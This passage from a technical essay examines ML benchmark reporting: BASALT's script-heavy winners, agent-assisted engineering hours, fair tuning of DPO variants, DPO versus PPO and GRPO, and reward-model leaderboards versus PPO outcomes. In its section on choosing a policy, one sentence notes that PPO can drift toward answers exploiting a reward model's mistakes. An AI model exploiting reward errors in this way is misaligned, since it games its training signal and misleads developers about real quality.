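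The benchmark's code includes an example for researchers to build on. It trains a small imitation model on top of VPT, following voggite's approach, which came third in 2022. The organizers evidently did not choose the example by rank alone, and GoUp's collection of detectors and scripts would have been a poor starting point for a new task.

### Whether to ask for the amount of feedback

The organizers had considered an effort figure early on. When Shah presented BASALT online in 2021, a reader asked whether the benchmark version would require participants to disclose how much task-specific feedback or data they had used. The reader also wondered whether this would be too hard to measure, since teams could use so many kinds of feedback.

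Shah answered that he would probably not ask for it. He expected nearly all papers in the near future to use only task-specific feedback, so the extra data would not be worth the hassle. He added that readers should still be able to work out the amount from the papers, which are supposed to include enough detail to reproduce the work, though a table would be more convenient. He wanted the reporting rules to suit many small projects comparable on roughly equal terms, rather than a single project on the scale of GPT.

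His first reason covers only the type of feedback. Two methods can both rely on task-specific data but use very different amounts, as KAIROS and obsidian did within months of the exchange. His second reason is partly valid. The competition reports give the number of images that KAIROS and GoUp labeled, but not the hours the teams spent on labeling or scripts, which are hard to infer from a description of the finished system. For example, 82,000 labels take about 46 hours at two seconds per image and about 228 hours at ten.

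In the same discussion, other readers objected that hand-written rules might be enough to solve these tasks. Shah replied that he did not expect such rules to do well unless people spent a great deal of time on them, more than they would need to build a system that learns from demonstrations. He also thought researchers using BASALT as a benchmark would be embarrassed to publish a paper based on special-case rules. Teams that relied heavily on scripts then won both competitions. Shah's prediction was about performance for a given amount of effort, so these wins alone don't refute it. Without knowing how many hours GoUp and UniTeam spent, nobody can tell whether GoUp found a more efficient approach or worked longer.

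### Engineering as a fair route to a working system

GoUp's supporters could reply that it built the best agents and that hand-written code is legitimate. Shah made a version of this argument. He did not want to ban strategies that designers of real systems could use, because those designers know what task they are building for. The 2021 proposal defines feedback as any information about the designer's intent, which would include a script. On this view, writing down how to build a wall and demonstrating it are both ways of telling the machine what to do, and it would be arbitrary to count only one as feedback.

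This is a good defense of GoUp's first place but a weaker reason to adopt its method, because an adopter has a different task and must redo part of the work. In an invented example, scripting takes 200 hours of engineering per task, while a reward-learning system takes 600 hours of engineering to build once and 20 hours of feedback per task. Scripting takes less time for one task (200 hours against 620) but more for four (800 against 680). Someone who can download the finished reward-learning system needs only the 20 hours of feedback per task.

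Scripts can also carry over between tasks to some extent, as GoUp showed by using the same pattern for all four. Some tasks remain hard to script however long people work on them. The BASALT organizers tried to choose such tasks but could not be sure they had succeeded. A win for scripts in Minecraft is therefore poor evidence about tasks such as training a chatbot to give tactful advice.

### Engineering hours when agents write the code

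Since 2022, AI agents have become able to do much of this engineering. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, counting eight hours of agent running time as a workday. The agents wrote code, monitored training runs and helped researchers with technical problems. They still needed supervision. In the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

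OpenAI published an update in November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers had also changed what they delegated, so better choices of task may explain part of the rise. Performance also varies by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) notes that the agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference.

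Reducing engineering hours can change which method takes less human effort. Suppose that, in the invented example, agents cut all engineering hours to a fifth and leave feedback hours unchanged.

| Human hours | 1 task | 4 tasks | 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts, without agents | 200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Reward learning, without agents | 620 | 680 | 800 |
| Scripts, with agents | 40 | 160 | 400 |
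| Reward learning, with agents | 140 | 200 | 320 |

For four tasks, scripting changes from taking more hours than reward learning to taking fewer, and the break-even point moves from between three and four tasks to six. If agents cut engineering time to a tenth, scripting would take 20 hours per task, the same as the feedback, and reward learning would never break even. Agents could reduce the difference by replacing some of the human judges, as language models did when they labeled most of Skywork's pairs, but people would still have to check that the labels match what they want.

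The human hours in the table also exclude the cost of the agents. The Rundown AI puts the median OpenAI researcher's agent use in October at $2,400 a day at list prices. A team that replaces an engineer with agents moves the expense from labor to compute, so a column for engineering hours alone would make the team's spending look lower than it is. If the agents also run the hyperparameter search, a single bill may cover both the engineering and the search budget.

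How much a person can do in an hour now also depends on which AI model they use. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned people to speed up a fine-tuning script using one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight. Two teams could therefore build the same method and report hours that differ by a factor of 1.8 only because one had the stronger model.

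Teams may also struggle to count the hours. In a post quoted in Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, METR called its measurements of time per task unreliable for developers who use several agents at once. The Rundown AI reports that more than two thirds of OpenAI researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four simultaneous agents.

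## Preference-optimization methods under equal tuning

Researchers can report exactly how many hyperparameter settings they tried for each method, whereas engineering hours are hard to count. Since 2023 they have published about 20 variants of DPO, generally with results that show an improvement. When other teams tuned DPO and its rivals with similar care, most of the differences between the leading methods shrank to a point or two, far less than the differences between settings of DPO alone.

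### The DPO and SimPO losses

DPO learns from a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a less-preferred answer $y_l$. The loss, which is the penalty that training reduces, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

As before, $\pi$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from it. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability.

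Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen introduced simple preference optimization (SimPO) in 2024. It drops the starting model from the formula and divides by length:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and $\gamma$ is a margin subtracted from the preferred answer's lead. Suppose the preferred answer has 100 tokens and a total log-probability of −80, and the other has 50 tokens and a total of −50. The other answer has the higher total because it is shorter, but the preferred answer has the higher average per token, −0.8 compared with −1.0. With $\beta = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 1.2$, the value in the brackets is 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, and the loss is 1.10. Without the margin, the loss would be 0.47, so the margin keeps the model learning from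 pairs it already ranks correctly.

SimPO also avoids running a second model during training. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng et al., 2026) reports that this saves about 20% of DPO's training time.

Most comparisons also include the variants identity preference optimization (IPO), Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO). *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes what each one changes. The last column below leaves out settings that all the methods share, such as the learning rate.

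| Method | Main change from DPO | Uses the starting model in the loss | Own hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | Yes | $\beta$ |
| IPO | Aims for a fixed gap between the two answers | Yes | $\beta$ |
| KTO | Learns from single answers labeled good or bad | Yes | $\beta$ and a weight for each label |
| ORPO | Combines imitation and preference learning in one stage | No | $\lambda$, the weight of the preference term |
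| SimPO | Divides by length and adds a margin | No | $\beta$ and $\gamma$ |

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers grows, so a model can overfit by pushing them ever further apart. IPO addresses this by penalizing the gap's squared distance from a fixed target of $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

### Unequal grids

A method with more hyperparameters usually gets a larger search grid. In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) proposed training a model with DPO or SimPO, then training the original model again with DPO, using the first trained model as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. To tune ordinary DPO and SimPO, they first fixed the learning rate and tried 7 values of $\beta$ for DPO and 12 settings for SimPO (2 values of $\beta$ with 6 of $\gamma$). They then tried four more learning rates with each method's two best settings.

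SimPO was tuned over 12 settings and DPO over 7, but the best of 12 equally good settings is expected to beat the best of 7 by only about 0.28 standard deviations. SimPO beat DPO by 9.9 points on Qwen2.5-7B-Base. The five extra settings could explain that gap only if scores across settings had a standard deviation of about 35 points. DPO won on the two models that already followed instructions, despite its smaller grid. The imbalance therefore has little effect on the comparison here, and readers can check this because Pan and colleagues published the grid.

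Tuning is often more unequal elsewhere. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) note in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* that researchers often compare the best result from a grid search on their new method with a baseline at fixed default settings.

### Comparisons that tuned each method

Ahrabian and colleagues ran hyperparameter grid searches for DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, their version of DPO that divides each log ratio by the answer's length. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on one dataset of safety and helpfulness comparisons, tested it on prompts from another, and scored its answers with a separate reward model. The experiments took roughly 86,000 GPU-hours.

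At their best settings, DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO scored within 0.05 points of each other, on a scale where DPO averaged 1.6. They differed more at weaker settings. The best DPO model beat the best SimPO model on 47.5% of prompts, but at the 75th percentile of each method's runs, DPO won on only 44.3%. Ahrabian and colleagues conclude that someone who can run only a small hyperparameter search is likely to get a better model from SimPO or LN-DPO than from DPO.

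Their grids were also unequal. DPO had 5 values of $\beta$, LN-DPO had 6, and SimPO had 24 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$. SimPO led by only about 0.04 points despite having almost five times as many settings as DPO, so the tie at the top is convincing. The robustness result depends more on the choice of ranges. DPO's values of $\beta$ spanned a factor of 50 and SimPO's a factor of 2.5, and a wider range is likely to include more bad settings. Ahrabian and colleagues did widen each range until the results leveled off or became erratic, which makes the choice less arbitrary.

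In *PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2024), DPO clearly outperformed IPO, ORPO and KTO. The team trained Falcon2-11B to prefer correct steps in school mathematics problems to the same steps with random digits. On GSM8K, a test of 1,319 such problems, DPO scored 58.91%, IPO 56.40%, ORPO 55.42% and KTO 54.59%. They report tuning each method extensively, but the tuning they describe favored DPO. They tuned DPO's optimizer, learning rate, training length and $\beta$, while for IPO and KTO they tuned $\beta$ and reused DPO's learning rate and training length.

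Lahlou and colleagues tried 18 combinations of settings for ORPO, and the best one had the lowest learning rate and the lowest $\lambda$ on the grid, so the right values may lie outside it. Its score corresponds to 731 correct answers, the same number as before any preference training. This version of ORPO had probably learned almost nothing. The researchers also chose settings by accuracy on the GSM8K test itself. With 1,319 problems, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so DPO's 2.5-point lead over IPO would be weak evidence even after a fair search.

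Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, came closer to equal tuning. They compared eight methods, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each. ORPO originally had no $\beta$, so they added one, and they gave it a separate first stage of imitation, as DPO has. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers with those of a reference model, this stage raised ORPO's score from 14.8% to 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. In another set-up, tuning the new $\beta$ added 3.5 points. ORPO's earlier disadvantage came largely from the surrounding training procedure.

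Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that, once tuned, the other methods do about as well as DPO or worse. In their own results, however, SimPO and ORPO did slightly better than DPO on Arena-Hard, a test with difficult user prompts. Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.5% with SimPO, 20.9% with ORPO, 19.1% with IPO and 19.0% with DPO, each with a margin of error of about two points. Four methods that push each answer's score up or down separately, instead of comparing two answers, did worse, at 13.5% to 17.3%. On an easier summarization task, nearly all eight methods won between 90% and 93% of comparisons.

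DPO scored higher than SimPO in a smaller test in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025). With the same model and data, DPO averaged 63.4 across 11 benchmarks, while SimPO averaged 62.4 after a sweep over four pairs of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ and two dataset sizes. Together, these studies don't support a stable ranking of DPO, SimPO, IPO and ORPO.

### Equal settings are not equal tuning

Researchers can also give every method the same settings, which takes less compute but can be unfair. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model using DPO and 19 variants, five times each, in a single codebase. On GSM8K, no variant beat DPO by a statistically significant margin, and only SimPO was significantly worse, scoring 38.2% against DPO's 49.8%.

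Poor settings could easily explain SimPO's last place. Li describes the settings as each method's published defaults, but lists a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 for SimPO. With those values, the preferred answer meets SimPO's target margin only when its average log-probability per token is at least 0.5/0.1 = 5 higher than the other answer's, which makes its typical token about 150 times as probable. With the settings that Pan and colleagues found best for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the required difference is 1.2/2.5 = 0.48, which makes the typical token about 1.6 times as probable.

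The lack of significant winners is also weaker evidence of equality than it sounds. ORPO beat DPO by an average of 4.1 points, a difference that was significant before correcting for 19 comparisons but not after. DPO's own scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across the five runs, so the experiment could have missed a real gain of a point or two.

On the 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO moved from last to first, scoring 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%. Li attributes the reversal to model size, particularly to how well the larger model followed the required answer format. Alternatively, the same fixed settings may have suited the larger model better.

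### How much DPO depends on its settings

*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski et al., October 2026) varied DPO's learning rate and $\beta$ on Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and tested them on 11 benchmarks. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart on an Arena-style scale, meaning the better model would win about 84.5% of comparisons. DPO's gain over the starting model was 176 points, equivalent to a 73.3% win rate. The worst settings left the model below its starting point.

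Mahadik and colleagues tested how well validation loss, the DPO loss on pairs held out from training, works for selecting settings. It is the obvious signal to use because it needs no judge and takes almost no compute. On a scale where 0 is the best setting and 1 the worst, the setting with the lowest validation loss averaged 0.62 on chat benchmarks and 0.50 on tests with fixed answers or rules. For the smallest model, that setting was the worst one on the chat benchmarks.

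Losses at different values of $\beta$ aren't directly comparable because $\beta$ appears inside the loss. But even with $\beta$ held fixed, the rank correlation between low loss and good overall performance ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes. Liao and colleagues found a similar problem with Mistral-7B, where training curves and validation results looked alike across settings but scores on the chat benchmark MT-Bench varied sharply.

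Settings also transferred badly between models and datasets. The best setting for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst of the nine shared settings for the 4-billion-parameter one. When Mahadik and colleagues switched to a different preference dataset, the previous best setting became the worst for the two largest models. They recommend a small new search for each model and dataset. Teams can save money by stopping bad runs early, since the ranking of settings after about 30% of training correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90.

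The result also depended on the benchmark. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate was five times as high on fixed-answer tests as on chat benchmarks. The benchmark used to rank methods can therefore determine which settings developers publish for a method, as well as the order of the methods. Mahadik and colleagues trained each setting only once, so chance may account for some of these differences, but it is very unlikely to explain a gap of 295 points.

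The training data can also matter more than the choice of loss. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) kept DPO's settings fixed and trained a Llama model on each of five public preference datasets. The model averaged 50.1 over 14 benchmarks before this training and between 50.2 and 54.0 after it, depending on the dataset. Since good settings depend on the data, part of that range may come from how well the fixed settings suited each dataset.

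Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, found an even larger effect when the test domain differed from the training domain. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarize Reddit posts, then tested it on news articles. DPO won 38% of comparisons with human-written summaries, KTO 51% and ORPO 35%. When the preferred answers in the training pairs were instead news summaries written by a larger model, the three methods won 79%, 83% and 82%. The new data raised every method's win rate by at least 30 points and narrowed the gap between the best and worst from 16 points to 4, but it also made the summaries less varied.

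### DPO against PPO

PPO differs from DPO more fundamentally than these variants do, because it trains on answers the model writes during training, while DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs that may not cover the model's current mistakes.

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), Shusheng Xu and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on tasks from dialogue to competitive programming. They first identified what PPO needed to perform well, such as large batches and careful scaling of the reward signal. With those in place, PPO beat DPO and the other methods on every task. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Hamish Ivison and colleagues found a smaller advantage for PPO, up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains. Better preference data improved some skills by up to 8%. The August 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites Xu's team when it cautions that a carefully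 tuned PPO can match or beat DPO on difficult alignment tasks.

These results don't show which method a team with a fixed budget should choose. PPO has to generate and score new answers throughout training, so the same compute allows fewer PPO runs than DPO runs. PPO also has more settings to tune. If a team has enough compute for either ten DPO runs or one PPO run, DPO could be the better choice even if PPO's best achievable score is higher.

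### How length control changed AlpacaEval's ranking

AlpacaEval's maintainers replaced the column used to rank models, which is rare for a popular leaderboard. The leaderboard originally ranked models by raw win rate, or how often an AI judge preferred their answers to those of a reference model. Such judges tend to favor long answers, so a developer could raise a model's rank by making it more verbose.

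In 2024 Yann Dubois and colleagues added a length-controlled win rate, which became the ranking column. They fitted a statistical model that predicts the judge's choice from the language model being tested, the difference in length between the two answers and the difficulty of the instruction. They used it to estimate what the win rate would have been if the two answers had been equally long. This raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Proprietary models, which often gave shorter answers, tended to rise. The largest drops were among open models trained with RLHF.

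Pan and colleagues published both win rates, so readers can see how the change affects a comparison of methods. A positive number in the win-rate columns below means SimPO led DPO.

| Starting model | SimPO's lead, raw win rate | SimPO's lead, length-controlled | SimPO's average length minus DPO's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Base | 1.1 | 2.6 | −92 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | −7.0 | −2.5 | −229 |
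| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 9.7 | 9.9 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −4.4 | −0.5 | −151 |

Length control helped SimPO most where its answers were much shorter than DPO's. It didn't reverse the order in any of these four cases, but it did elsewhere in the same results. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Pre-DPO scored higher with a DPO-trained reference than with a SimPO-trained one on raw win rate (59.4% to 55.5%), but lower after length control (53.3% to 54.6%). In Gorbatovski and colleagues' first comparison, DPO led ORPO on raw win rate (20.0% to 17.8%) but trailed after length control (23.4% to 24.1%), although both gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

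### Why developers adopted DPO and GRPO

DPO has remained the standard choice in open recipes, even though most of its variants first appeared in a table that ranked them above it. This suggests that developers don't simply adopt the method at the top of the table. Pan and colleagues list DeepSeek LLM, Mixtral, Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni among the models trained with DPO. The OLMo 3 team released a dataset for DPO training in 2025, and Mahadik and colleagues still described the method as widely used in October 2026. This evidence comes mostly from open models because companies rarely publish the recipes for their leading closed ones.

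The usual explanation for DPO's popularity is convenience. Djuhera and colleagues write that DPO became a favorite because it is efficient and simple, with no need for a reward model or new answers during training. Liao and colleagues say that researchers turned to such methods because RLHF has a complicated pipeline and needs a lot of computing power. Both explanations are general and don't document any particular decision.

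According to Meta's report on Llama 3 (2024), the developers tried PPO but chose DPO because it needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on tests of following instructions. The scores that informed this choice came from their own experiments. The Tülu 3 team also tested SimPO and found that it performed slightly worse than DPO. A laboratory that can run its own comparison has little need to rely on a public ranking of methods, though it may still use public benchmarks to judge the results.

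Cost also helped group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used to train its reasoning model R1. PPO's value function, which estimates the expected score, is often a network as large as the language model. GRPO instead has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares each one with the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

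$G$ is the number of answers, $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it. If two of four answers to a mathematics problem are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the correct answers get an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones get −1. DeepSeek says in its report on R1 (2025) that it used GRPO because dropping the value network saves resources.

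GRPO uses less compute than PPO but more than DPO, because the model still has to generate new answers during training. In Li's experiments, one version of GRPO used 46 times as much compute as the offline methods on the smallest model and scored slightly lower than the best of them. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it reached 58.0% on GSM8K, against 49.1% for DPO, and took about six times as long to train as plain imitation. Leaderboards may also have helped make GRPO popular, since R1's high scores on reasoning benchmarks drew attention to how DeepSeek trained it. In that case, a table that ranked models would have helped spread a training method, even though the developers had chosen it to save compute.

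DPO and GRPO are therefore counterexamples to a strong version of the adoption claim. Both spread partly because they were simpler or needed less compute, which no score column showed. Adding a training-compute column might have changed little, because engineers can see from the methods' descriptions that DPO needs no reward model and GRPO needs no value network.

A column could have more effect when it reports something readers cannot learn from a method's description. The DPO loss has a single extra hyperparameter, and its inventors reported good results with almost no tuning, so engineers had reason to expect an easy method. They could not tell from the formula that a poor choice of $\beta$ and learning rate could cancel the whole benefit, or that they might have to search again for every new model and dataset. A column with the spread of scores across settings would have shown them the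 risk.

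## Reward-model leaderboards and the models trained with them

DPO needs no reward model, but a team that trains on human preferences with PPO has to build or download one. A leaderboard such as RewardBench 2 is an obvious place to look for one. The team wants the reward model that will produce the best language model, but the table ranks reward models by how often they prefer the best of several existing answers, which is much easier to measure.

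### How the benchmarks score a reward model

RewardBench (2024) and RewardBench 2 (2025) both rely on accuracy. For a set $S$ of prompts, each with one correct or preferred answer $y^+$ and $K$ rejected answers $y_1^-, \dots, y_K^-$, the accuracy of a reward model $r$ is

$$\text{Acc}(r) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \mathbb{1}\left[\, r(x, y^+) > \max_{k} r(x, y_k^-) \,\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. If a reward model puts the right answer above any given wrong one 90% of the time, it scores 90% with one wrong answer per prompt, as in RewardBench. With three, as in RewardBench 2, it scores about 73% ($0.9^3$), assuming its mistakes are independent. The prompts in RewardBench 2 are also harder, and Malik and colleagues report that leading models score about 20 points lower on it than on RewardBench.

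Outside the ties category, only the order of the scores matters, so a reward model gets the same credit for scoring two answers 0.51 and 0.50 as for scoring them 5 and −5.

### Choosing an answer and training a policy

Engineers can use a reward model in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The language model doesn't change, and each request takes several times as much computing as a single answer. In training, an algorithm such as PPO uses the scores to change the language model, which can then answer without the reward model.

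Best-of-n chooses from a fixed set of answers using only the order of their scores. PPO also uses the size of the scores, and because it updates the policy in response to them, the policy can drift toward answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Malik and colleagues tested whether their benchmark predicts success in each use. For best-of-n, they used Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model trained only by imitation, to generate 16 answers to each prompt. The prompts came from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. They then used each of 113 reward models to select the answer it rated highest for each prompt. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average result of its selected answers was 0.87. They had also tried stronger language models, but these got so many of the 16 answers right that a reward model's selection made little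 difference.

The researchers ran PPO on the same language model with 17 different reward models and averaged each resulting model's scores on nine tests. The starting model scored 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on one of the preference datasets scored 60.3. The table groups the reward models by how closely they matched the policy.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Policy after PPO |
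|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the policy | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Matched, but weak | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Different starting model | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Different training prompts | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

The last two columns come from different sets of tests, so their values are comparable only within a column.

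The nine matched reward models' benchmark scores spanned almost 19 points, but the scores of the policies trained with them spanned only 1.2. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score, 55.5. The correlation between benchmark and policy scores is −0.26, which with nine models is no evidence of a relationship in either direction. Chance could also explain most of the 1.2 points, since two of the reward models had the same starting model, data, learning rate and training length, and their policies scored 0.8 points apart. Each policy's score is also the best of several saved versions and hyperparameter settings.

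The benchmark does identify reward models bad enough to make a policy worse. The worst one scored 6.1, and training with it lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0. Adding the three weak models to the nine raises the correlation from −0.26 to 0.88. A benchmark's designers can therefore obtain a high correlation by including some very poor models, but someone choosing among the leaders faces a correlation closer to −0.26.

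### On-policy answers and the mismatched group

An answer is on-policy if the model being trained wrote it, and off-policy otherwise. During PPO, the reward model scores only on-policy answers. The answers in RewardBench 2 came from 20 models and some human writers, so nearly all of them are off-policy for any particular model being trained.

Malik and colleagues call a reward model on-policy if it starts from the same model family as the policy. They found that its training prompts should also match those used in PPO. Three of their 17 reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model. Two others started from Tulu but were trained only on Skywork's preference data, whose prompts differ from the PPO prompts.

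These five reward models had some of the highest benchmark scores, but training with any of them produced a worse policy than training with any of the nine matched models. Among the five, the higher the benchmark score, the worse the policy. Their benchmark scores were 72.6, 72.1, 69.5, 67.1 and 65.8, and their policies scored 54.5, 55.8, 56.4, 57.0 and 58.5, respectively. The model that scored 72.6 had the best benchmark score and the best best-of-16 result of all 17, but training with it improved the policy by only 0.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for the matched model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark.

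The starting model seems to matter more than the prompts. A Llama-based reward model scored 69.5 on the benchmark, and its policy reached 56.4. Two Tulu-based reward models with the same training data and settings scored lower, at 60.0 and 58.9, but their policies scored higher, at 59.5 and 60.3. This is surprising because both families come from the same Llama 3.1 base model and differ only in the later training that turned it into an assistant.

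One possible reason is that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own model family. Malik and colleagues found this by having reward models score answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. A Llama-based reward model might therefore push a Tulu policy toward Llama-like writing that doesn't improve its test results, though the PPO experiment doesn't isolate this cause. The experiment also used only one policy, so it didn't test whether Llama-based reward models do better with a Llama policy, as they should if the match matters.

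The original RewardBench has the same problem as RewardBench 2. On it, the five mismatched models scored between 87.1 and 89.3, above all nine matched ones. A team that picked the top-scoring model on either leaderboard to train a Tulu policy would have chosen badly.

A table can give compute and search budget one column each, because each entry has a single value for both. The match between a reward model and a policy depends on both models, so a table with one row per reward model would need a separate column for every policy that readers might want to train. Filling those columns takes a lot of compute. Each PPO run took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours, while scoring an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the benchmark takes about eight minutes. Testing 100 reward models with five policies would take 384,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 13 for the accuracy table.

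### Why an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

Even a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can be a poor choice for training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to reward variance, which measures how far apart a reward model's scores are for the answers a policy is likely to write. For a policy $\pi$ and prompt $x$, it is

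$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi}\left[\left(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\right)^2\right]$$

The right-hand side is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn at random from the policy.

Suppose a policy writes answers A, B and C with equal probability, and their true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. Two reward models score them as follows.

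| | A | B | C | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 3 of 3 | 0.0003 |
| Second reward model | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2 of 3 | 0.087 |

A policy-gradient method such as PPO makes an answer more likely in proportion to its current probability and to how far its score exceeds the average. The average score is 0.50 with both reward models, so the push toward A is $\frac{1}{3} \times 0.02$ with the first and $\frac{1}{3} \times 0.40$ with the second, which is 20 times as strong. In the simplest version of the method, one step of size 1 raises the probability of A from 33.3% to 33.6% with the first model and to 37.9% with the second. The expected true reward rises by 0.002 and 0.029, respectively. The policy improves faster with the second reward model, even though that model ranks B and C in the wrong order.

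Multiplying the first model's scores by 20 would fix this example, and Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. A difference can remain after rescaling, because a reward model may use most of its range to separate answers that this particular policy almost never writes. Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power $-1/3$, so a 1,000-fold drop in variance makes this lower bound ten times as long.

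The experiment testing the theory used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for the true reward. Five reward models were trained on ArmoRM's judgments and differed in how many of their training comparisons involved the policy's own answers. A sixth was made by squeezing the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small language model.

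| Reward model | Variance on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The last column is closest to what a leaderboard measures, and it ranks the trained reward models in the table in the opposite order to the other two columns. The perfectly accurate model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Each correlation rests on six reward models, one of them built to have perfect accuracy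 and low variance, so the negative correlation with accuracy isn't a general rule.

High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise with them. The reward model that produced the largest rise in true reward differed between policies. The match between reward model and policy therefore matters for a second reason, which is that a reward model can give one policy's answers clearly different scores and another policy's answers nearly identical ones.

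Variance affects how quickly a policy improves, so its importance depends on how long a team trains. Engineers usually stop after a few passes through the data, because a policy trained longer on an imperfect reward model can get worse. In the first experiment, training on some of the imperfect reward models worked better at first than training on the true reward, but the gains leveled off sooner.

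### Counting only the errors that do harm

If only some ranking errors slow training, a better accuracy score might leave out the rest. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) develops such a measure. Suppose a reward model gives a policy's answers to a prompt an average score of 0.5, and scores the preferred answer 0.2 and the rejected one 0.3. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but the new measure doesn't, because both answers score below the policy's average and training generally makes both less likely.

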